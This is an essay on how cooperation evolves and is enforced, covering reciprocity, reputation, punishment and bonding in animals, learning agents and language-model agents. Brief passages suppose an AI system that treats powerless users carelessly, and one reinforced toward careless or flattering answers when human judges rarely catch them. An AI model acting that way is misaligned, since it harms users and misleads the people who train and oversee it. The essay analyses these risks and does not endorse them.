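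It is hard to tell whether small birds that gather to harass a predator are returning favours. Field experiments on pied flycatchers suggest that birds help neighbours who helped them before. But parents with a nest nearby often start the attack, and later arrivals run less risk and gain more from driving the predator away, so they might join even if nobody returned the favour.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reciprocity. Earl and colleagues argue that the fame of tit-for-tat led many field biologists to look only for strict, immediate retaliation between partners who cannot leave each other. Real animals can shift gradually from less helpful partners to more helpful ones while also favouring relatives. On a broader definition that includes such shifts, help is reciprocal whenever giving it causes the giver to receive more help in return.

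The evidence for the broader definition is better. In an experiment on dwarf mongooses, researchers played recordings that made particular animals seem to be standing guard more often, and those animals got more grooming from the group later that day. This response doesn't require keeping track of favours. An animal could come to like companions it associates with good experiences, and avoid the others. It might then help them because it likes them, even though selection favoured the habit because it brings help in return.

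Bats, starlings and mongooses are only distantly related, so their reciprocity probably evolved separately. All three live in lasting groups and can tell individuals apart. Vampire bats and superb starlings can also live for well over a decade, and both need help at times they cannot predict, when a hunt fails or the rains are poor.

Nobody knows how many species live this way without returning favours, because reciprocity is hard to detect. In the starling study, Earl and colleagues needed only 3 breeding seasons of data to detect that birds favour relatives, but at least 27 to detect reciprocity. In a shorter study, they would have attributed all the helping to kinship. A lack of evidence for reciprocity in other species is therefore only weak evidence that it is absent.

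### When reciprocity is stable for learners

An artificial agent can keep a complete record of every encounter, so observation is not a problem. Geng and colleagues worked out which strategies are stable when two Q-learners play the repeated donation game and can see what both did in the previous round. A strategy is stable if, when both agents use it, the action it prescribes after each of the four possible results of the previous round earns strictly more discounted reward than the alternative. Learning brings the agents back to a stable strategy after a small disturbance.

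When the agents rarely explore, grim trigger is stable if γ is above c/b, for the reason given at the start of this section. Win-stay lose-shift requires more patience because its punishment lasts only one round. An agent that keeps once earns 3 now and 0 in the next round, and then both agents return to giving. Giving would have earned it 2 in each of those rounds, so giving is better if 2 + 2γ is more than 3, which means γ must be above 1/2. In general, γ must be above c/(b − c).

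Tit-for-tat is never stable in this sense. A tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on what the agent does now, so giving is always the better reply if γ is above 1/3, even straight after the partner has kept, and keeping is always better if γ is below 1/3. Either way, the agent gains nothing by following tit-for-tat, which gives after some rounds and keeps after others. A patient learner that faces a tit-for-tat player will therefore learn to give every time. It will lose its own readiness to retaliate, even though the same readiness in its partner is what made cooperating worthwhile.

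Game theorists often list tit-for-tat as a Nash equilibrium. This weaker test doesn't require that players would gain by punishing a defection, because two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never see one. Garrido-Merchán applies it to the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and finds that grim trigger sustains cooperation if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, and tit-for-tat if γ is at least 2/3. Cooperation under tit-for-tat requires more patience because a less patient player could profit by alternating between defection and cooperation. Grim trigger prevents this by never cooperating again after a defection.

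Exploration changes the thresholds. These are the conditions for stability that follow from the formulas of Geng and colleagues when b = 3 and c = 1:

| Strategy used by both agents | Hardly any exploration | Random choice in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | Any γ | Any γ |
| Grim trigger | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.39 and 0.97 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | γ above 0.5 | γ above 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | Never | Never |
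| Always give | Never | Never |

Grim trigger works only when the discount factor γ, which measures agents' patience, is below a certain limit. Once both agents are keeping, they return to cooperation only if both happen to give in the same round. A very patient agent therefore does better to go on giving until its partner gives by chance, so the threat of permanent punishment is gone. Many training set-ups use a γ of 0.99, which is above the limit when agents choose at random in 10% of rounds.

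### Stable does not mean reached

Always defecting is also stable at every value of γ, so we can't predict from these conditions alone where learners will end up. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents that started out defecting moved to win-stay lose-shift. They switched because they learned from small samples of play, which made their value estimates fluctuate. In a related experiment with a stag hunt, agents that learned from larger samples kept defecting.

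Other pairs of learners have often failed to cooperate. In 1996 Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found that a Q-learner readily learned to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player but had much more trouble learning to cooperate with another learner. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues showed that pairs of independent policy-gradient learners tend to end in mutual defection. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of Q-learners that reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on the learning rate and γ.

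Wolfe and Plotkin explain how such learners get trapped. They describe a player by two numbers, the probability of giving after the partner gave and the probability of giving after the partner kept. The difference between them is the player's responsiveness. If a learner gives slightly more often, it pays c each time, and its partner gives more often in proportion to the partner's responsiveness, R. Giving more therefore pays only when

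Rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, giving is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 33 percentage points more likely to give after receiving than after not receiving. Players with randomly chosen strategies show no such difference on average, so early in training players learn to keep rather than give. If everyone learns this before enough responsive partners appear, cooperation never becomes worthwhile.

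Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners that started with random strategies. Giving provided the recipient with twice what the giver lost. Each learner adjusted its strategy in the direction that most increased its own average payoff against all the others. When all learned at the same speed, they ended in unconditional defection. When their learning rates varied widely, they ended in generous tit-for-tat. In both cases the learners first stopped giving to partners who had not given. In the varied group, slow learners still responded strongly to partners who gave, so others gained by cooperating with them. This led the group to generous tit-for-tat.

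*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) found that agents with fewer neighbours cooperated more. In the study, 32 deep Q-learners (Q-learners that use neural networks) each played only their neighbours on a network and could see their opponent's last action. In random networks where each pair had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

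### Learning that takes the partner's learning into account

An independent learner does not account for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns next. Foerster and colleagues built agents that calculate this effect before each update. Such an agent can learn that retaliating teaches its partner to cooperate, and pairs of these agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

With this method, the agent must assume a particular learning rule for its partner, and the assumption is wrong if the partner is making the same kind of calculation. Later researchers avoided this problem by letting slow learners watch fast ones over many updates, but they had to decide in advance which agents would be slow and which fast.

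In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that neither device is necessary. Their agents are neural networks that remember the whole match and are rewarded only for their own payoffs. A match lasts 100 rounds, with payoffs equal to those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. An agent plays half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of giving, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has.

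Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard policy-gradient method, A2C, and with a new method in which an agent learns to predict how a match will go and favours actions with better predicted results. The researchers repeated the training with 10 random seeds, then analysed the process to see how it worked.

At first, the agents trained only against fixed strategies. They learned to work out a partner's strategy and switch to the most profitable response during the match. The network's weights don't change during a match, so the agents adapted by using their memory of earlier rounds.

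Adapting in this way leaves an agent open to extortion. An extorting player gives just often enough to make giving worthwhile for its partner, but keeps often enough to take the larger share. Weis and colleagues froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 per round that steady mutual cooperation would have paid.

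Finally, they let two extorting agents play each other. Each made giving worthwhile for the other, so each adapted by giving more during the match. Training then reinforced the change, and the pair moved towards full cooperation. With A2C, this last step was unreliable, and some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

Two further tests support this explanation. The learning agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them at the start of each match who or what they were playing, and also when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. In both tests, the agents didn't need to work out their partner's strategy during play, so they had less reason to become adaptive, and extortion works only on a partner that adapts.

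These results suggest that variety among partners is an important condition for cooperation, as Wolfe and Plotkin also found with learning rates. Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to language models because these models already adapt to what they read within a conversation. Other researchers have begun training language models in repeated games. But the experiment used small networks and a game with two actions, and its matches had a fixed length, which a more capable agent could exploit by defecting near the end.

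The agents began to cooperate because their attempts to exploit each other failed, and no agent's reward included its partner's payoff. Their cooperation is therefore not evidence that they cared about each other.

### Cooperation without shared rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) builds more of the disposition into the agent. The agent never sees its partner's reward. It predicts how the partner will respond to each possible action, then uses its own value estimates to judge how good the result would be if it were in the partner's place. It adds this value to its own value for the action. The effect is similar to a built-in social preference, except that the agent assumes its partner wants what it would want in the partner's place.

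An agent that always acted on this sum was easy to exploit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, it averaged 0.7 against a standard selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. The researchers therefore gave the agent a second policy that subtracts the partner's imagined value, so that the agent tries to make its partner worse off. The agent switches to this policy for a fixed number of rounds when its partner's actions have harmed it too much, then returns to cooperating.

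With this threat in place, the same kind of selfish learner learned to cooperate. The two players together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two selfish learners earned 2. The threat worked even when both agents were still learning. The cooperative agent's behaviour reflects its design, but the selfish learner learned to cooperate from its own reward, so its behaviour shows what an ordinary learner does when its partner can retaliate.

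Retaliation was less useful in a small version of *Cleanup*, where agents can "zap" each other, disabling the target for five rounds. The retaliating agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. Total reward was about 16, compared with 18 when the agent never switched to its hostile policy and 14 for two selfish learners, though these figures varied widely between runs. The agents' main problem in this game is dividing up the work, and an agent can't use punishment to show its partner which job to do. The method has also been limited to two players, so it is always clear who defected.

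### Partners who cannot retaliate

In all these cases, cooperation depends on the partner's ability to respond. In Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, a partner who treats the learner the same way whatever it does, whether by always giving or by never giving, has a responsiveness of zero. A learner that gives to such a partner loses c without changing what it receives. Reciprocity therefore doesn't protect partners who give unconditionally or are too weak to react.

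The experiments support this. The selfish learner that cooperated with a retaliating partner took nearly everything from one that never retaliated. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues cooperated with each other but mostly defected once they recognised a partner as a fixed strategy that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Son and colleagues found a similar effect when they let agents choose their partners. When agents could see an opponent's identity but only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions, because defectors could choose unconditional cooperators and avoid those that retaliated.

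A partner who cannot retaliate may still be safe if the agent can't tell it apart from one who can. Suppose that a share m of partners reciprocate fully and the rest never respond. An agent that must treat all of them alike gains by giving if mb is more than c, which in the running example means m is above one third. But an agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can find out which kind it is by keeping once and seeing whether the partner retaliates.

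Many users of AI systems have little power to reward or punish how a system treats them. A user who doesn't notice that an answer was careless can't respond to it, and one who does notice may be unable to affect the system's later reward. If a system had learned to treat people well only because they could reciprocate, it would have no reason to treat these users well once it could recognise them. They would have to rely on other protection, such as observers who learn of the mistreatment and respond on their behalf.

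## Reputation, choice of partner and punishment

Reciprocity fails when two parties never meet again or when one of them can't respond. Giving can still leave an individual better off than keeping if onlookers treat givers better, if partners choose givers and leave non-givers, or if others punish non-givers.

### Onlookers

In indirect reciprocity, a player who gives to others later receives help from third parties who know about it. Suppose that a player's reputation is good if its latest action was to give and bad if it was to keep, a rule that theorists call image scoring. Players meet a new partner in each round. They know the partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. They give only to partners they think have a good reputation.

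A player who gives loses c now and receives b from its next partner. If it had kept, that partner would have known with probability q and given nothing. A good reputation is therefore worth qb in the next round, or γqb today. Geng and colleagues found that cooperation of this kind is stable among learners only if

γq > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must exceed 1/3 when information is perfect (q = 1), the same threshold as for partners who meet repeatedly. If players know only half of their partners' reputations (q = 0.5), γ must exceed 2/3. If q is one third or less, no value of γ is high enough.

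The flaw in image scoring is that a player who refuses to help gets the same bad reputation whether its partner is good or bad. Giving to a bad partner earns the same γqb as giving to a good one, so a self-interested player should give to both. But once everyone does that, a bad reputation has no consequences. Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by making their agents always refuse to give to bad partners, so the agents only had to learn how to treat good ones.

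Norms that take the recipient's reputation into account can solve the problem. Theorists have identified eight such norms, the "leading eight", under which a good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good. Geng and colleagues found that cooperation is stable under all eight if information is nearly perfect and γ is above c/b. In their simulations, learners that started out never helping could reach cooperation under each of these norms.

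The cleaner wrasse is a well-tested case in animals. This small reef fish eats parasites off larger fish, called clients, but it prefers to eat their protective mucus. Most clients have no way to cheat a cleaner in return, so they can't play tit-for-tat. But other clients often watch while they wait.

In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter tested both the onlookers and the cleaners. They put a client in the middle of a tank, with a cleaner behind a one-way mirror on each side. One cleaner ate prawn smeared on a model fish, so it appeared to be cleaning, while the other largely ignored its model. Clients spent more than half their time near the first cleaner, both in the original experiment and in a repeat the next year, each with 14 clients. Neither cleaner cheated by biting, so this test did not show that clients avoid cheats. According to the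 University of Queensland, a later study found that large reef fish avoided cleaners they had seen bite.

Bshary and Grutter tested cleaners using plates in place of clients. Each plate held two flakes of fish food and two pieces of prawn. Cleaners prefer prawn, so eating it represented biting a client's mucus, and the researchers removed a plate as soon as a cleaner ate prawn from it. For 12 of the 24 cleaners, a second plate represented an onlooker, and the researchers removed it too if the cleaner ate prawn from the first. These cleaners could get five items if they ate only the flakes on the first plate and then moved to the second, but only three if they ate prawn from the first. They left the prawn in a median of 7 out of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 for cleaners whose two plates were independent.

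Neither the clients nor the cleaner need to understand reputation. Clients can react to what they see at that moment, and a cleaner has more than 2,000 interactions a day in which to learn what happens after it bites a client.

Reputation rewards good behaviour only when others can see it. Some cleaners attract large clients by rubbing small ones with their fins, then bite the large ones. In *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) injected cleaners with cortisol, a stress hormone, to imitate a need for extra energy. Cleaners from a reef with many fish then rubbed small clients more and bit large clients more than small ones. Cleaners from a quieter reef, where onlookers matter less, bit more, especially small clients. The experiment compared only two reefs, and the fish from the busy one changed mainly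 by biting small clients less, so it is weak evidence of deception. But it suggests that cleaners learn to manage their reputations where other fish often watch them.

### Choosing and dropping partners

A badly treated partner can also leave. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* describes how client fish with access to several cleaning stations swim away when a cleaner fish bites them, while those with access to only one station usually chase the cleaner.

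The threat of leaving works only if a new partner is hard to find. Suppose two players give in every round and each earn 2 per round. If one keeps, it loses its partner and spends the next round alone. It earns 1 more now but 2 less in the next round, so giving is better if γ is above 1/2. If it could find an equally generous partner at once, it could keep in every round and earn 3 each time.

Legumes such as peas and soybeans drop partners without moving. Bacteria called rhizobia live in swellings on the plant's roots, called nodules, and fix nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In return, the plant supplies them with carbon. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply, and several strains often share one plant, so a strain that fixes little can live off a plant that other strains keep healthy.

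Peas can't select good strains of bacteria in advance, because the nodule forms before the bacteria inside it start to fix nitrogen. The plants later give some nodules less carbon. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* calls this a sanction, to distinguish it from choosing a partner before infection, though its effect on the bacteria is close to that of being dropped as a partner.

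Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, grew peas with three nearly identical strains of bacteria. One fixed nitrogen at the normal rate, one at about 67% of that rate and one at about 43%. They measured nodule size, which reflects how much carbon a nodule receives from the plant. The middle strain's nodules were smaller when it shared a plant with the best strain than when it was alone, but not when it shared one with the worst. So a nodule's carbon supply depends on how well the plant's other nodules perform.

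They then divided each plant's roots between two pots, with a different strain in each. The weaker strain still had smaller nodules, and the difference was about the same as when both strains grew in both pots. The plant must therefore compare strains across its whole root system.

An earlier experiment on soybeans showed that such treatment reduces the bacteria's reproduction. Researchers replaced the air around some roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as the same strain in normal air. The plants seem to have penalised them by letting less oxygen into the nodules where they lived.

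Weak strains can avoid being cut off if they are common enough. As the 43% strain occupied more of a pea plant's nodules, its nodules grew larger, and they approached the size of the best strain's when it occupied most of the plant's nodules. A plant with few good nodules can't get enough nitrogen by feeding only those, so cutting off supplies, like leaving a partner, works only when there is a better alternative.

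Partner choice can have the same effect on artificial agents. In 2020 Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi let selfish reinforcement learners choose their partners, and the agents learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with others. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, choice also helped defectors find unconditional cooperators, but a longer record of behaviour reduced the problem. When agents could see an opponent's identity and its last five or ten actions, more than half of interactions ended in mutual cooperation.

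### Punishment

A punishment makes keeping worse without anyone having to leave. If others detect a player who keeps with probability d and then impose a penalty p, giving pays when

dp > c.

With c = 1 and a penalty of 4, others must catch more than a quarter of those who keep for the penalty to deter keeping. But punishing usually makes the punisher worse off, while the whole group benefits if others behave better as a result. Each member would therefore prefer that someone else do it, which makes punishment itself a social dilemma.

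Punishment can benefit the punisher, as it does in insect colonies. Honeybee workers can lay male eggs, but other workers find and eat most of them, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody policed them. A worker that lays eggs does no other work in their model, so each additional layer makes the colony less productive and leaves the other layers a smaller share of the males. In a large colony, the share of workers laying eggs should settle at

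(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the relatedness between workers. If the queen has mated once, r is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which reduces r to about 0.3 and raises the predicted share to 54%. In fact, fewer than one honeybee worker in 1,000 lays eggs in a colony with a queen, so relatedness alone can't explain their restraint.

*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with several species of wasp. In species that destroyed workers' eggs more effectively, fewer workers laid eggs. This policing stops when a colony loses its queen, and about 40% of honeybee workers then lay eggs, fairly close to the predicted 54%.

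In colonies without a queen, fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, the pattern is reversed, so policing seems to outweigh kinship. These comparisons cover only about ten species, some of them closely related to each other. Losing a queen also removes the future brood that workers would have helped to raise, so the end of policing may not explain all of the increase in laying.

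Honeybee workers can benefit from policing because they are more closely related to the queen's sons (relatedness of 0.25) than to other workers' sons (about 0.15 on average). Eating another worker's egg therefore makes room for a closer relative. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* discusses another possible benefit, that the colony produces more when fewer workers spend time reproducing.

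Neither explanation covers every case. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* leave each other's eggs alone in new colonies and destroy them in large ones. Relatedness doesn't explain this change, because it stays the same as the colony grows. Damage to the colony doesn't explain it either, because egg-laying by workers would do the most damage when the colony is small.

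Policing also favours ways of avoiding it. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing.

### Cooperation without kindness

In each of these cases, how an individual treats others affects what it gets, and those who respond benefit from doing so. A client that avoids a biting cleaner keeps its mucus. A plant that feeds its productive nodules gets more nitrogen for its carbon, and a policing bee helps closer relatives. Enforcement therefore doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice for the common good.

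These responses don't require concern for others either. Plants have no nervous system, so feelings are not a plausible explanation for how a pea treats its bacteria. Cleaner fish may have feelings about their clients, but they would gain by not eating mucus in front of an audience even if they had none. Plants, fish and insects are also so distantly related that they are unlikely to have inherited a shared mechanism for enforcing cooperation. This makes it more plausible that machines would respond to the same pressures, as long as their reward depends on how others react to them.

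### Moral rules in different societies

Humans can also enforce cooperation through moral rules, which people learn from each other. Rules may spread by cultural selection if people copy successful individuals or groups. If all societies face similar social dilemmas, they should end up with some similar rules.

In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues published a survey of ethnographic records from 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. People approved of the behaviour in 961 of the 962 cases where the records included a judgement. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software that counts morally relevant words to extend the survey to another 196 societies. They again found most of the seven in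 most societies.

These societies are not independent samples, just as 900 species of social wasp are not 900 origins of social life. Neighbours borrow rules, related peoples inherit them, and empires and religions spread them across continents. The first survey took its societies from 60 different cultural areas, which reduces the problem without removing it. The records may also describe unfamiliar customs in their writers' own moral terms. The surveys are good evidence that approval of cooperation is widespread, but much weaker evidence of how many times it arose separately.

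### Learning how to judge

Designers supplied part of the reputation system for earlier artificial agents. Some agents applied a fixed rule for judging others, and some received extra reward for a good reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that learned how to judge others while learning how to act.

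Each of the ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours on a network. One part of the agent combines the neighbours' scores with its own, as a form of gossip. A second part updates the score of the agent's latest partner, using their last two encounters. A third part uses the scores to decide whether to give.

The rewards from the game train all three parts together, and nobody tells the agents that giving is good or that a high score is desirable. The training also pushes each agent's gossip-based scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. This makes it easier for the agents to agree, although Song and colleagues describe the system as learning entirely from the game's rewards.

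In a donation game with random pairs, these agents learned to cooperate with each other, while standard learners ended up defecting. Cooperation was lower without gossip and never emerged without updates from direct experience. Gossip can only spread information about an agent's behavior after someone has observed it.

Song and colleagues also placed one learning agent among nine with fixed rules, seven that took reputation into account and two that gave unconditionally. The learner cooperated with the seven and kept slightly more often with the other two. Song and colleagues explain that exploiting the two completely would have damaged its reputation with the rest. So gossip can partly protect partners who never retaliate, as long as others hear how they are treated and respond.

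### Norms among language-model agents

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied how groups of language-model agents form norms. The agents fish in a shared lake and starve if they catch too little, but the stock collapses if they catch too much. They don't know the formula that links their fishing to their payoffs. In each round they choose how hard to fish, and they can punish another agent at a loss to themselves. They can also see how some of the others have fared. Each agent then proposes a norm in ordinary language, and the group votes on which to adopt.

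The researchers started some agents with selfish norms, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and others with altruistic ones, such as preserving the lake for future generations. They tested seven language models from 2024 and 2025 and stopped each run after 50 rounds if the group had survived that long.

In further tests with some of the models, groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results collapsed soonest, after about 16 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from others lasted about 18 rounds, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Agents that see only who is doing well may copy someone who is overfishing, whereas a vote gives them a shared limit.

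The study gives weaker evidence for the effect of punishment. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, the fish stock collapsed faster without punishment, but the researchers did not report the same test with language models. The models' weights also stayed fixed throughout, so nothing selected for a cooperative disposition. The agents' norms came partly from their training, and models from the same company tended to produce similar norms.

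### Useless and harmful norms

Punishment can sustain a norm whether or not the norm does any good, because the condition for it to work, dp > c, doesn't include the benefit b. If a group fines anyone who skips a pointless ritual that costs 1, people are better off performing the ritual under the same condition that makes them better off giving.

Reputation works in the same way. In γq > c/b, b is the help a person with a good reputation later receives, which need not be related to how they earned that reputation. Suppose people help only those who perform the ritual. With b = 3 and c = 1, each person gains by performing it if γq is above 1/3. The condition would be the same if the required act were informing on a neighbour, even though the neighbour would be worse off.

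In some experiments, artificial agents have developed or enforced norms with no obvious moral basis. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to forage for berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. Agents learned to avoid the poison better when others punished them for eating it. A second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave the agents more practice in enforcing rules. The agents enforced both taboos in the same way.

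When the agents trained by Song and colleagues could all gossip with one another, they developed their own odd norm in which they tended to defect against partners they had last cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had last defected against. People would probably call this unfair, but it supported a good deal of cooperation overall.

A norm that sounds kind can also cause harm. In the fishing study, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms caught so little that agents starved, even though the lake had plenty of fish.

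Training on human approval has a similar weakness, because the people who judge a model's answers act as its enforcers. If every careless answer gains the model 1 point and getting caught deducts 4, carelessness raises its average score when judges catch it less than a quarter of the time. If the judges prefer flattery to an honest correction, training will reinforce flattery.

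## Attachment, comforting and empathy

Plants and insects can enforce cooperation without caring about each other. People more readily see concern in an animal that stays with its mate, grooms a frightened companion or frees a trapped one. An animal can show one of these behaviours without the others. Seeking company is a preference for being near others, and a fish in a shoal may have it without caring which fish it swims with. A pair bond is a lasting preference for one particular mate. In emotional contagion, an animal that perceives another's fear or calm comes to share it. A frightened bird can alarm its whole flock without any of them coming to its aid. Comforting is friendly contact with an animal in distress, and rescue is an attempt to free another from danger.

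### Why some mammals live in pairs

Biologists call a species socially monogamous if males and females live in pairs, even if they sometimes mate with others. About 90% of bird species are socially monogamous. *What's in a Moment* puts the figure for mammals at 4–5%, while *Male infanticide leads to social monogamy in primates* (Opie, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) puts it below 3%. Female mammals carry and nurse the young themselves, so a male can usually father more offspring by leaving to look for other mates.

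Where females live far apart, however, a male can't keep rivals away from several at once and may do best to guard one. He may also stay to protect his young from other males. A nursing mother is often slow to conceive again, so another male who kills her infant can father one of his own with her sooner.

In 2013 two teams compared these explanations and reached opposite conclusions. Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock classified about 2,500 mammal species and inferred that pair living had evolved 61 times, nearly always in lineages whose females had lived alone. They found no link to infanticide. Opie and colleagues studied 230 primate species and inferred that pair living mostly evolved where males often killed infants, and that infanticide tended to decline afterward. In their reconstruction, females began to occupy separate ranges only after pair living evolved. Their argument depends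 on this order, because pair living was more strongly correlated with separate ranges than with infanticide.

De Waal and Gavrilets (2013), in a commentary on the two studies, noted that the teams had also classified mating systems differently. But the teams agreed that care by fathers is more likely a result of monogamy than its cause.

Infanticide does not always lead to pair living. It causes an estimated 34% of infant deaths in one population of gorillas and 64% in one of langurs, and neither species lives in pairs. Opie and colleagues suggest that these animals need larger groups for protection against predators.

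Newer data also cast doubt on the starting point of their reconstruction, in which the ancestors of monogamous primates lived in groups and mated with several partners. A later analysis of field observations from 498 populations of 223 species, described in *Ancestors of primates lived in pairs* from the French research agency CNRS, suggests that the ancestor of all primates already lived in pairs, though not rigidly. If so, some monogamous primates may have kept this arrangement, and infanticide would not explain how it began. According to the University of Zurich, these early pairs were probably not sexually faithful and did not share infant care. They may have stayed together to keep warm or fend off competitors.

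AI training has no mates to guard or infants to protect, so these pressures don't carry over. A learner could still come to favour one partner if that partner were hard to replace, but in most training environments partners are easy to replace.

### Gene activity in monogamous species

Pair living evolved separately in many groups of animals, but their brains may have changed in similar ways. *Conserved transcriptomic profiles underpin monogamy across vertebrates* (Young, Ferkin and colleagues, 2019) compared gene activity in the brains of breeding males from five pairs of related species. Each pair had one monogamous and one non-monogamous species. The pairs were mice, voles, songbirds, poison frogs and cichlid fish, whose last common ancestor lived about 450 million years ago. Gene activity tended to change in the same direction when a lineage became monogamous. *Evolution Used Same Genetic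 Formula to Turn Animals Monogamous* (Airhart, 2019) reports that the team found 24 genes that followed this pattern.

Young and colleagues call this evidence of a universal mechanism, which is a strong claim to base on five comparisons and three animals per species. They also counted a species as monogamous only if partners shared some of the care of offspring, so some of the genes may be related more to parenting than to bonding. Gene activity also responds to experience, so some of the differences could be effects of living with a mate.

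Renn et al. (2018) made a similar comparison within cichlids, where monogamy has evolved several times. They linked 331 genes to monogamy (about 6% of those they measured), and about four in five of the 331 were more active in monogamous fish. They found no such link for the group of signalling molecules that includes oxytocin, the best-known candidate for a "bonding" system.

If the five lineages did reuse the same genes, that is deep homology, and their origins were not fully independent.

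### Oxytocin and the spread of fear

Oxytocin triggers the release of milk in mammals and also acts in the brain. *Oxytocin Receptors Regulate Social Preference in Zebrafish* explains that slightly different versions of it occur in every vertebrate researchers have examined. If oxytocin affects social behaviour in the same way in distantly related species, that behaviour may have a shared origin.

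In *Oxytocin regulation of social transmission of fear in zebrafish*, Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues tested whether zebrafish need oxytocin to pick up fear from other fish. An injured zebrafish releases a substance from its skin that makes other fish dart about and then freeze. The researchers put this substance into a tank holding a shoal, while an observer fish watched from a neighbouring tank where it could not smell the substance. Normal observers froze more when the shoal was distressed, but fish with mutations that disabled oxytocin or either of its two receptors did not. Injecting oxytocin into the fish that lacked it restored the response.

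To test whether observers recognise another fish's state or only copy its movements, the researchers showed each observer two videos of the same fish, one swimming calmly and one in distress, and then two videos in which it swam calmly. Normal observers preferred the side where the fish had been distressed, although both videos now looked alike. The mutants preferred the other side, even though they had turned towards the distressed fish just as much when it was visible. Akinrinade and colleagues conclude that oxytocin helps zebrafish recognise fear in others. They suggest that approaching a distressed fish might be a way of helping it, but say this needs more evidence. The observers could also have been looking for information about the danger.

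Oxytocin has a similar effect in mice. *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* reports that oxytocin strengthened the fear mice pick up from watching others, while a drug that blocks its receptor prevented this. Neither oxytocin nor the drug changed how mice learned fear from their own experience. Oxytocin also acts on corresponding parts of the brain in fish and mice.

These similarities make deep homology more likely than independent evolution, but they don't prove it. The biologist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press (2023) that oxytocin works like a thermostat that sets what is socially important in a situation. Separate lineages could easily have recruited such a system for the same new purpose. Either way, the fish and the mouse are not two independent pieces of evidence about machines, because both started with oxytocin.

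Contagious fear doesn't require concern for others either. A fish that freezes when its neighbours freeze may escape a predator it has not seen. Calm can spread too. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* describes an experiment in which zebrafish given an anti-anxiety drug moved away from the bottom of the tank, and untreated fish in the same tank also became calmer.

### Voles that bond without the oxytocin receptor

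Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs, while closely related meadow voles do not. For decades, experiments suggested that oxytocin was essential to these bonds. Giving it to prairie voles made them bond, and drugs that blocked its receptor prevented bonding.

*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of voles bred with different mutations in the receptor's gene, which were made by gene editing. Tests confirmed that none of the lines had a working receptor. Each vole lived with a normal partner of the opposite sex for a week, then chose between its partner and a stranger. Males and females from all three lines huddled longer with their partners than with strangers, as normal voles do. They also generally attacked strangers more than partners, although the males of one line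 showed no significant difference.

The mutant voles also cared for their young, and some mothers managed to nurse, whereas in mice all pups die soon after birth if the mother lacks the receptor. The mutant voles raised fewer and lighter pups than normal voles, so the receptor still matters for milk or nursing.

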